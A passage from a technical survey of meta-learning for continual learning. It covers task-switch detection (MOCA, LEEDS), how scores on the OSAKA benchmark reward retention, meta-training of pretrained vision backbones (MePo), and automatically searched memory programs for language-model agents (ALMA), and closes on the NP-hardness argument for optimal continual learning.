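For example, suppose MOCA assigns 90% probability to a run of 20 examples and 10% to a new task. The learner with 20 examples gave the next label a probability of 0.01, and the fresh learner gave it 0.2. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the probability of a new task rises to 69% after one surprising example. Because this probability changes gradually, gradients can pass through it, and the outer loop can train the learner on practice streams that nobody has divided into tasks.

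The learner inside MOCA can be one such as ALPaCA or, for classification, a Bayesian relative of Prototypical Networks. On Mini-ImageNet, Harrison and colleagues kept five broad labels, such as dog breeds, and replaced the class behind each label at every switch. At every switching rate, MOCA beat learners that always used the last 5, 10 or 50 examples.

But MOCA assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the practice tasks, and in its experiments they did. *Online Adaptation of Learned Vehicle Dynamics Model with Meta-Learning Approach* (2024), which uses OSAKA to predict how a vehicle moves, objects that this gives no guarantee for new tasks. MOCA also starts from the same learned prior after every switch, even if an old task returns. Caccia and colleagues didn't test MOCA. It would probably detect a switch to font classification quickly, but its encoder stays fixed, so it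 could have the same trouble as ANIL in learning the fonts.

Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Design for Online Meta-Learning with Task Boundary Detection*, reused the three OSAKA streams to test LEEDS, a method that detects task switches and unfamiliar data separately. It detects a switch from a high loss, and unfamiliar data from an energy score computed from the network's outputs. It updates the starting weights once on a familiar task and after every batch on an unfamiliar one. With 10-step tasks, LEEDS reached 96.4% on MNIST and 82.9% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 92.5% and 76.2% for an enhanced Continual-MAML.

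These scores aren't comparable with the original ones, because the model now gets labelled examples of the current task before each test, even right after a task switch. ANIL still scored only 42.1% and 40.1%, which is stronger evidence against its fixed features than the original experiment provided.

### Is the score fair to methods that retain everything?

OSAKA's score allows a learner to forget a task as long as it relearns the task quickly when the task returns. A method that uses capacity to protect old answers gets credit only if those answers become useful again. A rare task that fills 1% of the stream can change the score by at most one percentage point, even if forgetting it would be disastrous. Caccia and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that learns about new patients and forgets how to diagnose an earlier population.

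The changing labels are a bigger problem for such methods than the score is. If an image's correct answer is its character in one task and its font in another, no single classifier can get both right, however much it remembers. GeMCL would average all images with the same label together, as it did in the domain-incremental tests. A method that retains everything would also need to recognise the current task. This is a fair requirement if labels change this way in the real stream, but a method can fail it without having forgotten anything.

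*Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) describes another weakness of accuracy along the stream, which is that a method can score well by exploiting repeated labels. On a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes, a classifier that ignored the image and repeated the previous label was right 50% of the time. A network that trained only on recent images reached about 80%, but at the end of the stream it got only 5% of the earlier images right. Hammoud and colleagues therefore tested on images slightly further ahead in the stream, where repeating labels no longer worked. On that measure, methods that remembered more also adapted better. OSAKA's batches seem to contain every class of the task equally, so repeating labels shouldn't work there, but it could on a less carefully built stream.

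Reporting both scores would avoid some of these problems. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends tracking performance on new and old tasks together throughout the sequence. It notes that on the LIBERO benchmark, plain sequential fine-tuning can transfer better to new tasks than lifelong-learning methods, even though it retains less of the old ones.

### When retention pays

Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, work out when remembering old tasks improves accuracy along the stream. They compare a learner that trains on all data so far with one that resets at each switch and trains only on the current task. Both make the same number of updates. The advantage of retaining everything is

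$$\text{TE}=(\delta_{\text{reset}}-\delta_{\text{retain}})-I$$

where $\delta$ is the average extra error while a learner is still learning the task. $I$ is how much worse the retaining learner ends up after both have converged, because it has to compromise between tasks.

The extra error from starting over matters less as tasks get longer, but $I$ doesn't shrink. So if $I$ is positive, resetting is better once tasks are long enough. Suppose the extra error adds up to 60 over a task for the learner that resets and 10 for the one that retains, and $I$ is 0.05. Resetting is then better on tasks longer than $(60-10)/0.05=1{,}000$ steps.

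In their experiments, retaining everything raised average accuracy from 46.5% to 68.1% on CLEAR, where the same ten classes change slowly over a decade of photographs. On a sequence of five unrelated image datasets, it lowered accuracy from 47.0% to 43.0%. Slow change may also explain why Hammoud and colleagues found that memory helps adaptation, since a landmark keeps its name and most of its appearance, so old photographs remain useful.

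The best solution can lie between the two extremes. In a simulation where tasks drift at random, Lanzillota and colleagues calculated how many recent tasks a learner should train on. The best number was 173 when each task lasted one step, 17 when it lasted ten, and 2 when it lasted a hundred. When each task lasted a thousand steps, it was best to train on only the current one. The exact results assume simple quadratic losses, and the experiments with deep networks support the same pattern without proving it. Lanzillota and colleagues stress that their results show retention isn't always optimal, not that it is harmful. They add that it remains the right goal where memory matters for its own sake.

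By this argument, OSAKA's short tasks, which keep coming from the same few sources, favour retention, while its conflicting labels favour resetting. Continual-MAML avoids part of the conflict because it retains a good starting point instead of the old answers. Neither learner in the comparison by Lanzillota and colleagues has a meta-trained starting point, but their formula suggests that one would make relearning easier, so forgetting would become better than retention at shorter task lengths.

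## MePo: training a pretrained model on made-up task sequences

Most of the learners so far started from untrained networks, so they learned nearly everything about images from practice episodes. Much recent work on continual learning starts instead from a vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of photographs in about 21,000 classes. The best-known methods keep that model frozen and train small extra inputs, called prompts, on the stream. MePo (Meta Post-Refinement) adds a short meta-training stage between pretraining and the real stream. It usually raises accuracy, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from practising on sequences and how much from extra training on related images.

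### Prompts for a frozen model

A vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, put a few trained tokens in front of the image's own. On CIFAR-100, their method, L2P, handles each training image like this:

1. The frozen model computes the image's features.
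2. L2P compares the features with ten trained keys. Each key belongs to a prompt of five tokens, and L2P picks the five prompts whose keys match best.
3. The frozen model runs again with these 25 extra tokens in front of the image, and an output layer predicts the class.
4. Gradient descent updates the output layer and the chosen prompts, and moves their keys closer to the image's features.

Prompts and keys together add only 0.05% to the model's size. Similar images tend to share prompts, while very different images can use separate ones that don't overwrite each other. On a stream of five unrelated datasets, replacing the pool with a single prompt lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 52.0%. *DualPrompt* (2022) adds a prompt that all tasks share. Both methods can match an image to the wrong prompt. *Key-Value Pair-Free Continual Learner via Task-Specific Prompt-Prototype* (2026) gives the example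 of a Persian cat that gets the prompt for a tabby.

L2P reached 83.8% on class-incremental CIFAR-100 without a replay buffer. Fine-tuning the whole pretrained model reached 33.6%, and replay with 50 stored images per class reached 82.5%. Wang and colleagues didn't compare L2P with any meta-continual method. The closest comparison is ACL's test with a frozen vision Transformer, where ACL scored well below prompt methods.

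The pretrained features probably contribute more to the performance of prompt methods than the prompts do. *SLCA* (2023) did better than L2P and DualPrompt by fine-tuning the whole model with a low learning rate and then correcting the output layer. *When Prompt-based Incremental Learning Does Not Meet Strong Pretraining* (2023) found that prompt methods can get stuck if later tasks are too different from the pretraining data.

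### Streams with blurred boundaries

Prompts also learn poorly when each image arrives only once. The MePo experiments use such a stream, called Si-Blurry, with five sessions. Half of the classes each appear in only one session. The other half are "blurry", and 10% of their images are scattered at random over the sessions, so old classes can appear among new ones. The model is not told which session an image belongs to. The main score is accuracy on all classes seen so far, averaged over the stream.

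*Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains prompts for these streams before they begin. Its method, MISA, splits pretraining images into two parts. It takes a small step that lowers the loss on one part, in effect a one-step inner loop, and trains the prompts to do well on the other part despite that step. During the stream, MISA also ignores the output scores of absent classes, so new images don't push those scores down.

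### How MePo practises

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MePo*, meta-train the whole backbone (the pretrained model without its output layer). Their practice episodes come from ImageNet-1K, a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 classes:

```
given: pretrained backbone θ
for each round:
    take 100 classes with 400 images each
    hold out some images of every class
    divide the classes into T' practice tasks
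    θ' ← θ
    for t = 1 ... T':                        (inner loop)
        train θ' and an output layer on task t
    train θ' on held-out images of all classes, mixed
    θ ← θ + η_meta · (θ' − θ)                (outer update)
```

The last line is the Reptile update that MER also uses, and it needs no second-order gradients. For the backbone pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21K, 50 rounds were enough. They process about 2 million images, or 0.15% of the number used in pretraining, and take about 12 hours on one consumer graphics card. The backbone then stays frozen during the real stream, while a method such as L2P or MISA trains its prompts and output layer. MePo therefore carries over a set of features, as OML does.

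It isn't obvious that this teaches the backbone anything about sequences. By the analysis that Sun and colleagues give, one round moves the backbone by

$$\theta'-\theta\approx-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T'}\nabla L_t(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{joint}}(\theta)$$

where $L_t$ is the loss on practice task $t$ and $L_{\text{joint}}$ the loss on the held-out images. Ordinary training on all the images mixed together would move it in much the same direction. The order of the tasks matters only in smaller terms. Learning task A and then task B ends about $\eta^2 H_B\nabla L_A$ away from learning both at once, where $H_B$ contains the second derivatives of B's loss.

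Sun and colleagues argue that meta-training shrinks this difference because it lowers both $H_B$ and $\nabla L_A$. But the objective in their proof is the sum of the losses, which ordinary training would also minimise, and a low sum doesn't guarantee small second derivatives. The proof also leaves out the output layer, which learns 100 times faster than the backbone, so the order of the tasks could have a larger effect through that layer. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether MePo is better than plain extra training.

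### Aligning features with a covariance matrix

MePo's other part has no outer loop. After meta-training, it computes the average features of each of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, and from these averages a covariance matrix $\Sigma_{\text{pre}}$, which records how much each feature varies between classes and which features vary together. During the stream, it computes a similar matrix $\Sigma_{\text{cur}}$ from each batch of 64 images. Both matrices are then factorised as $\Sigma=LL^{\top}$, with $L$ lower-triangular, and each image's features $f$ become

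$$f_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,f+\alpha\,f\,L_{\text{cur}}^{-1}L_{\text{pre}}$$

With a single feature, this only rescales it. If the feature has a standard deviation of 4 in the batch and 2 in the reference, full alignment turns a value of 6 into 3, and $\alpha=0.5$ gives 4.5. Alignment is meant to stop a small, unbalanced batch from distorting the features the output layer learns from.

Sun and colleagues state that full alignment gives the batch exactly the reference covariance, but the formula as written doesn't guarantee this when features are correlated. The follow-up paper, *MePo++* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), describes the same formula more cautiously, as a move towards the reference.

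### Gains on three datasets

The downstream streams came from CIFAR-100, from ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes) and from CUB-200 (200 bird species). The "labels" backbone was pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21K. The "mixed" one was pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned with labels on ImageNet-1K, and the "no labels" one never had any. Each cell gives the average accuracy along the stream in per cent, without MePo and then with it:

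| Backbone | Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | L2P | 78.1 → 83.6 | 42.4 → 58.7 | 61.0 → 64.9 |
| Labels | MISA | 80.4 → 82.3 | 51.5 → 54.9 | 65.4 → 68.1 |
| Mixed | L2P | 69.2 → 78.8 | 42.7 → 62.7 | 39.2 → 48.4 |
| Mixed | MISA | 62.9 → 78.0 | 50.9 → 64.2 | 42.8 → 55.3 |
| No labels | L2P | 64.5 → 75.8 | 33.7 → 55.3 | 16.2 → 40.9 |
| No labels | MISA | 65.3 → 75.8 | 40.9 → 57.0 | 18.6 → 49.3 |

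MePo improves every result in this table, most of all where the backbone did badly without it. For the backbone pretrained without labels, some of the gain may come from the labels in MePo's practice tasks.

Some of the figures may be unreliable. *MePo++* gives 48.0% instead of 58.7% for L2P on ImageNet-R with the first backbone. The lower figure seems more likely to be right, since it means a gain of 5.6 points, close to L2P's gains on the other two datasets. In the original paper, MePo lowered DualPrompt's final accuracy with the mixed backbone on all three datasets, for example from 67.2% to 58.0% on CIFAR-100. *MePo++* reports the same scores with MePo but lower ones without it, which turns all three losses into gains. The MISA scores in the table match the best result from six values of $\alpha$ for each dataset, so they are probably a little too high.

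### Meta-training or more training?

Sun and colleagues tested MePo's two parts separately on ImageNet-R. MVP is another prompt method for blurred streams:

| Backbone | Method | Neither part | Meta-training | Covariance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | MVP | 41.5 | 46.3 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| Labels | MISA | 51.5 | 52.4 | 53.6 | 54.9 |
| Mixed | MISA | 50.9 | 56.7 | 57.7 | 64.2 |
| No labels | MISA | 40.9 | 50.2 | 44.2 | 57.0 |

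With MISA and the strongest backbone, meta-training alone raised accuracy by less than a point on ImageNet-R and lowered it slightly on CUB-200. Most of the gain came from the covariance matrix, whereas with MVP most of it came from meta-training.

These runs compare meta-training only with no extra training, so they can't separate the effect of meta-training from that of extra training in general. *MePo++* adds this control by giving the backbone pretrained with labels different kinds of extra training, then running DualPrompt on CIFAR-100. Ordinary training on mixed data changed average accuracy by +0.3 points, training on tasks in sequence without an outer loop by 0.0, and OML by −0.2. MetaPrep, the new version of meta-training, added 4.3 points. It added 4.5 on ImageNet-R but only 0.9 on CUB-200.

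This comparison is the best evidence that the outer loop does something useful. It also weakens the idea that labels explain the gains, because MetaPrep uses clusters of unlabelled images as its classes. However, it tests MetaPrep rather than the original MePo, and only on the strongest backbone. The same control would be more useful on the other two backbones, where the gains are much larger.

The advantage over OML is also uncertain. In the original paper, OML's objective improved MISA by 0.6 points on ImageNet-R with the mixed backbone, compared with about 6 for MePo's. But when *MePo++* combined each kind of meta-training with its own improved alignment, on the backbone pretrained with labels, OML came out slightly ahead of the original MePo:

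| Meta-training | DualPrompt | MISA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 52.6 |
| OML | 46.9 | 54.5 |
| MePo | 45.5 | 54.1 |
| MetaPrep | 47.3 | 55.2 |

Results varied by about two points between task orders, so the lower three rows are hard to tell apart. Neither paper tests whether the output layer's starting values matter, although resetting the last layer explained much of the benefit of OML-style training on Omniglot.

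### How new are the real streams?

The real streams differ from the practice sequences. Gradient descent changes the whole backbone on the practice sequences, but only the prompts and the output layer on the real streams. The real streams also have blurred boundaries between tasks, and their number of tasks can differ.

With MISA on ImageNet-R, practice on five tasks raised accuracy by 2.7 points on a five-task stream and by 1.7 on a 20-task stream. Practice on 50 tasks raised it by 3.1 and 2.6 points, respectively. Longer practice seems to help a little more on longer streams, but the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. There is no sign of the collapse that Transformers trained from scratch showed on longer streams, which is not very surprising, since MePo uses gradient descent to learn during the stream.

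Reducing the number of training images is a harder test for MePo. With only a fifth of the images and the strongest backbone, MePo lowered MISA's average accuracy by 1.3 to 2.2 points on all three datasets. With the mixed backbone, it still raised accuracy by 8 to 15 points.

In the domain-incremental setting, MePo also raised L2P's final accuracy, from 93.7% to 95.4% on CORe50, a set of household objects filmed in different surroundings, and from 37.2% to 39.8% on DomainNet.

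To test MePo on really different images, Sun and colleagues used chest X-rays and traffic signs. With MePo, MISA's average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 72.0% on the X-rays but only from 56.5% to 57.0% on the signs, where DualPrompt's fell from 32.2% to 32.0%. They count these datasets among those where MePo's gains tend to be larger, but these results don't support that. The results also don't show that MePo fails on unfamiliar images, because both tests used the strongest backbone, with which MISA gained only two to three points on the ordinary datasets too.

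### Overlap between practice and test classes

All 200 classes of ImageNet-R belong to ImageNet-1K, the source of MePo's practice tasks. If every round draws 100 new classes, each class has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once in 50 rounds. The practice tasks would then include photographs of nearly every object whose drawings the backbone later has to recognise. If Sun and colleagues drew the 100 classes only once, about 20 of them would be ImageNet-R classes. The covariance matrix uses all 1,000 classes either way.

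The pretraining data also overlaps with the test, since ImageNet-21K contains these classes too. This raises the accuracy of every method that uses the backbone, so high scores on such streams are weak evidence of learning new kinds of objects. The pretraining overlap can't by itself explain MePo's gains, because the comparison without MePo starts from the same backbone, but overlap between the practice tasks and the test could.

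The most relevant experiment replaces ImageNet-1K with CIFAR-100 as the source of practice tasks, using the backbone pretrained with labels. Average accuracy in per cent:

| Method and test stream | No MePo | Practice on CIFAR-100 | Practice on ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P, ImageNet-R | 42.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 |
| L2P, CUB-200 | 61.0 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| MISA, ImageNet-R | 51.5 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| MISA, CUB-200 | 65.4 | 68.5 | 68.1 |

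For MISA, practice on tiny photographs from another dataset worked just as well, which is good evidence that overlap isn't the main explanation there. With the same change, L2P lost about half of its gain on ImageNet-R. But *MePo++* reports the 58.7% figure as 48.0%, and if the lower number is right, practice on CIFAR-100 was better.

CIFAR-100 has some overlap with ImageNet-R, and this test doesn't cover the weaker backbones, where MePo gained most. A cleaner test, which neither paper reports, would use only the 800 ImageNet-1K classes absent from ImageNet-R, both for practice and for computing the covariance matrix, and would cover all three backbones.

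## ALMA: memory programs for language-model agents, found by automated search

ALMA's outer loop writes a program, whereas in all the methods so far it adjusts numbers, such as a network's weights or step sizes. In *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026) had a language model write and revise Python code that stores an agent's experience and looks it up later. The programs beat human-designed memories on most tests, but each program was tested only in the game used in the search that found it.

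### The agent and its memory

A language-model agent plays a text game by reading a description of its situation and writing a command, such as "go to drawer 10". Its weights stay fixed, so without a memory it starts every task from scratch.

A memory program consists of an update procedure $U$, a database $D$ and a retrieval procedure $R$. In the inner loop, the agent attempts a stream of $N$ tasks without any help from the memory, and the program processes the logs in order:

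$$D_j=U(\tau_j,\,f_j,\,D_{j-1}),\qquad e_i=R(D_N,\,s_i)$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the log of the attempt at task $j$, and $f_j$ is that attempt's score. The agent then attempts other tasks from the same game. For a task that opens with situation $s_i$, the program adds the text $e_i$ to the agent's prompt. The code for $U$ and $R$ is the learned learning rule, and the database holds what the agent has learned using that rule.

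A program's score is the agent's average success on these other tasks. Because the agent never returns to the tasks in the stream, the score measures forward transfer but not forgetting.

### One search step

The outer loop keeps an archive of every program so far. It starts with a single program that GPT-5 writes from a bare template. One step goes like this:

1. Pick up to five programs from the archive.
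2. For each one, GPT-5 reads the code, the success rate and a sample of logs. It judges which retrieved texts were useful and lists changes in order of priority.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the program.
4. Try the new program on five tasks. If it crashes, GPT-5 gets up to three attempts to repair it.
5. Score the program with an agent that runs on GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, and add the program, its score and some logs to the archive.

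The choice in step 1 favours programs that did well and that the search has seldom picked. With the published settings, the formula for the probability of picking a program simplifies to

$$p\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\big(2\,\sigma(f-f_0)\big)}{1+t}$$

where $f$ is the program's success rate, $f_0$ is the rate without memory, $t$ is how often the search has picked the program before, and $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A program with three earlier picks is a quarter as likely to be chosen as an equally good one with none. Success can change the odds by a factor of about seven at most, so mediocre programs stay in play.

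For each game, Xiong and colleagues ran 11 steps, which produced 43 programs. The practice data for ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, was only 30 tasks, 15 for filling the memory and 15 for scoring. The Omniglot learners in the first section practised on 800,000 episodes, while ALMA scored all 43 ALFWorld programs on what amounts to a single episode. This can work only because GPT-5 has already learned a lot about programming and games. The top score among 43 programs tested on 15 tasks is also partly luck, so the separate test tasks matter a great deal.

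### The program for MiniHack

MiniHack is a set of small dungeon games based on NetHack, with maps drawn in keyboard characters. In many of them, the agent has to find the stairs. Before each task, the best program that the search found for MiniHack does the following:

1. It extracts the goal, the inventory and the eight neighbouring squares from the opening screen. If the goal mentions stairs and some are nearby, it works out the first move towards them.
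2. It looks for similar earlier tasks, keeps the two with the highest rewards, and has a small language model turn each into a short lesson.
3. It consults a graph of facts, such as "walls block movement", with a running count of the evidence for each.
4. It retrieves stored strategies and safety tips, which the small model condenses into a plan and a few bullet points.
5. It adds rules for the next moves, such as leaving space behind a boulder before pushing it.

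After a task, the program counts how often the agent walked into walls or went back and forth. The small model then summarises the attempt as strategies, pitfalls and risks, and the program stores them.

Much of this advice doesn't come from the agent's experience. The rules in step 5 are fixed code, the graph starts with facts about boulders and traps, and the route to the stairs needs no database. The code also translates NetHack's name for a Japanese bow, "yumi", into "bow". Some of the improvement over having no memory may therefore come from what GPT-5 knew about the game when it wrote the program. Running the program with an empty database would show how much, but the MiniHack tests don't include this.

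The advice can also be poor. In a published example, the program marks all eight directions as open and suggests going east or north, but later warns against both as "blocked", probably because another part of the code ignores the distance to a wall. It also recommends using a potion of sickness when health is low, though in NetHack this potion harms whoever drinks it.

The programs for ALFWorld and TextWorld, a text adventure, mostly store where objects are and how rooms connect. The program for Baba Is AI, a puzzle game in which the player can rewrite the rules, keeps a library of strategies, as the MiniHack program does.

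### Results on new tasks

Xiong and colleagues compared ALMA with four human-designed memories. Trajectory Retrieval shows the agent the full log of the most similar earlier task. ReasoningBank stores lessons from each task, and Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps one list of tips for all tasks. G-Memory links tasks, insights and key steps in a graph. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent with GPT-5-nano as the agent, then with the stronger GPT-5-mini:

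| Memory | ALFWorld | TextWorld | Baba Is AI | MiniHack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 / 67.6 | 5.4 / 60.5 | 9.5 / 21.4 | 6.7 / 15.0 | 6.1 / 41.1 |
| Trajectory Retrieval | 5.2 / 80.0 | 2.7 / 67.0 | 19.0 / 30.9 | 7.5 / 16.7 | 8.6 / 48.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 5.2 / 67.1 | 5.3 / 56.1 | 9.5 / 21.4 | 9.8 / 15.8 | 7.5 / 40.1 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 5.7 / 78.6 | 4.3 / 57.8 | 9.5 / 38.0 | 9.2 / 11.7 | 7.2 / 46.5 |
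| G-Memory | 7.6 / 74.8 | 2.1 / 68.8 | 14.3 / 26.2 | 6.8 / 14.2 | 7.7 / 46.0 |
| ALMA | 12.4 / 87.1 | 6.2 / 75.0 | 19.0 / 33.3 | 11.7 / 20.0 | 12.3 / 53.9 |

ALMA has the highest average with both models. Trajectory Retrieval, which only copies an old log into the prompt, is the simplest human design and has the highest average among them.

ALMA's designs did not beat the human ones on Baba Is AI, although the abstract claims they did on all benchmarks. Trajectory Retrieval tied with ALMA when the agent ran on GPT-5-nano, and Dynamic Cheatsheet beat it with GPT-5-mini. But the test was small. The percentages are consistent with 14 tasks attempted three times each, which would make Dynamic Cheatsheet's lead 16 successes to 14. The evidence from ALFWorld is much stronger, because ALMA's lead there over the best human design with GPT-5-mini comes from 70 tasks.

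ALMA also had an advantage over the human designs because its search could try 43 programs in each game, with a description of the game in the prompt. The human designs were general methods that nobody had adapted to these games in the same way. The results therefore show that automated tailoring helps, but not that GPT-5 has better ideas about memory than people do.

### A stronger agent, a longer stream and unfamiliar rooms

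The search used only GPT-5-nano, but the programs it found also help GPT-5-mini, a stronger agent. The average gain over no memory is larger with GPT-5-mini (12.8 points) than with GPT-5-nano (6.2 points). One likely reason is that a stronger agent produces better logs. Based on their success rates without memory, GPT-5-nano would complete about two of the 70 ALFWorld tasks used to fill the memory, and GPT-5-mini about 47.

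Programs that perform about equally well during the search can perform very differently with another model. Xiong and colleagues also tried a greedy search on ALFWorld, always revising the best program so far. With GPT-5-nano, the model used in the search, its final program scored 11.9%, one fewer success than ALMA's in 210 attempts. With GPT-5-mini, it scored 77.1%, ten points below ALMA's and also below Trajectory Retrieval and Dynamic Cheatsheet. Xiong and colleagues take the result as support for their broader search, but they ran each search only once, so ALMA's lead may be due to chance.

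The ALFWorld test also used a longer stream than the search, with 70 tasks to fill the memory instead of 15. Xiong and colleagues varied this number from 0 to 70 and found that ALMA's program learned faster from a few tasks and gained more from additional ones than the human designs did. This is length generalisation, though over a modest range. More tasks did not always help, perhaps because some logs were less useful than others.

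In a harder test, the researchers filled the memory with 70 ordinary ALFWorld tasks, then switched to tasks with objects and rules absent from the game's training tasks. The program could keep adding to its database during the new tasks. The agent succeeded on 84.1% of them, more than with any human-designed memory program. This suggests the program can handle some change in its tasks, though the new ones were still household chores with the same kinds of commands.

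The paper and its appendices report no test in which a program from one game runs in another. The MiniHack program would probably do badly at household chores, because without a map to read it would fall back on generic tips about exploring. The search procedure did work in all four games, but it had to start again in each.

The program itself stays fixed after the search. Xiong and colleagues would like ALMA to redesign its memory during deployment, but the agent would have to attempt many tasks to evaluate each new version.

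### Streams that give a memory something to reuse

ALMA takes its tasks from existing benchmarks, so it's hard to know how much the experience from one task could help with another. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls this directly. In its compositional streams, later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or ways of working from earlier ones. For example, an agent might write a function that reads dates and later need it to sort a log file. *AGENTCL* also has naive streams, which don't ensure that such reuse is possible.

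Suppose one memory design finds a reusable solution 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, and the agent fails without that solution. If 5 tasks in 100 allow reuse, the designs' overall success rates differ by 2 percentage points, which random variation could easily hide. If 50 tasks allow it, they differ by 20 points.

Across coding, research and reasoning tasks, Shu and colleagues found that the results of different memory designs differed little on naive streams, while compositional streams showed more clearly which designs learned from experience. On naive streams and on separate held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent perform worse.

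Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists accuracies from Shu and colleagues of 66.7% on a compositional stream of coding problems and 44.5% on a naive one. The listing gives no scores without memory, and one stream may be easier, so the 22-point difference doesn't show how much memory helped. On held-out coding problems, the site lists 71.7% after the compositional stream and 70.8% after the naive one. If the same system produced both, practice with reusable solutions hardly helped with problems outside the stream.

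*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on tasks that also share something to discover, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy. It reports that keeping earlier tasks in the prompt worked better than dedicated memory systems. ALMA's experiments don't include this comparison. Their closest equivalent is Trajectory Retrieval, which shows the agent only one old log because space in the prompt is limited.

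*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes an agent that repairs code and writes down useful instructions. An instruction from one family of tasks could hurt performance on another. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, although the agent still has all its old instructions. Retrieving instructions only within the same family raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. Over 27 other streams, this method beat a shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so updating a shared memory was slightly worse than not updating it.

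### Moving a memory design to other tasks

*M★* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later tried some of the transfer tests missing from ALMA. Like ALMA, it searches for memory programs, but it uses newer models and a wider range of tasks: long conversations, household chores, and medical, legal and financial questions. Its programs came first on seven of eight measures. On unfamiliar household tasks, the agent succeeded 88.1% of the time, compared with 73.8% without memory. But GEPA, which only improves the agent's prompt, reached 85.7%, a difference of about one task in a test of 50. On familiar household tasks, GEPA combined with a simple search of past experience reached 82%, compared with 70% for *M★*.

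Pan and colleagues also found that always revising the best program lowered the score on conversations from 0.459 to 0.381, which supports ALMA's broader search. After testing programs on benchmarks they hadn't been optimised for, the researchers concluded that a memory's structure should be optimised for the task the agent will use it for. Human designs can also transfer poorly between tasks. In *AutoMem* (2026), one that did well on a web-browsing benchmark did worse than no memory on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants.

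Another option is to transfer a trained model that manages the memory. Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Remember*, train such a "memory copilot" and apply it to new tasks where the stored memories don't help. They report better transfer between tasks than several other methods on ALFWorld and two other simulated environments. Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, also use learned memory management, and report gains of up to 15.2 points over other memory methods across six benchmarks.

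*MemSteer* (2026) directly tests whether a frozen design transfers. The search optimised a memory design for one benchmark, ATM-Bench, and the design was then used unchanged to answer questions about records from another, RHELM. It beat a basic keyword search by 4.1 points, or by 5.3 when it could also use external data. Optimising it further on RHELM improved it again. The benefit of the search therefore extended beyond the benchmark it used, although both benchmarks involve answering questions from stored records, so they differ less than household-chore tasks and dungeon tasks do.

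Transfer between people was less reliable. A design optimised on the histories of six users slightly improved accuracy for one new user and reduced it for another.

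## What decides whether a learned learning rule transfers

Memory designs for language-model agents transferred well to some new tasks and badly to others, and earlier image learners had similarly mixed results. The main general argument against expecting transfer is a proof that optimal continual learning is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no practical algorithm can learn optimally on every problem. The main argument in favour is that a learner may stop memorising its practice tasks and begin to learn in a general way once those tasks are varied enough.

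### The NP-hardness argument

Suppose a criterion decides whether a model with weights $\theta$ is good enough on a task, for instance by setting a limit on its error. Let $S_t$ be the set of all weights that are good enough on task $t$. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, call a learner optimal if its weights after every task satisfy

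$$\theta_t\in S_1\cap S_2\cap\dots\cap S_t$$

For example, suppose a model with two weights predicts $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The first task has a single example, $x=(1,1)$ with $y=2$, so any weights that add up to 2 fit it, and the learner might reach $(1,1)$. The second task has $x=(1,0)$ with $y=2$, which requires $w_1=2$. The smallest change to the weights gives $(2,1)$, but then the model predicts 3 on the first task. Only $(2,0)$ fits both tasks, and a learner that kept only its current weights doesn't have enough information to find it.

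Finding a point in the intersection is at least as hard as deciding whether the sets overlap at all. Knoblauch and colleagues build their proof on this, with three main premises:

1. After every new task, the learner must still be good enough on each earlier one. A good average doesn't count.
2. It must manage this for every sequence that the allowed tasks can form.
3. The allowed tasks are so varied that the sets $S_t$, or their intersections, include every polytope (a shape with flat sides, in any number of dimensions) or every member of another family of shapes, the tropical hypersurfaces.

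The second premise is very strict. If a third task had $x=(1,0)$ with $y=5$, no weights could fit both that task and the second, so no learner would be optimal even with unlimited time.

Knoblauch and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a linear model whose prediction for every example must lie within a fixed distance of the right answer. This model doesn't seem to show hardness, because each example puts two linear inequalities on the weights, and a learner that stores them all can find suitable weights in polynomial time by linear programming. Hardness is much more plausible for neural networks, but it isn't specific to continual learning. Fitting even a very small network to one dataset is NP-hard in the worst case, yet gradient descent routinely trains large ones.

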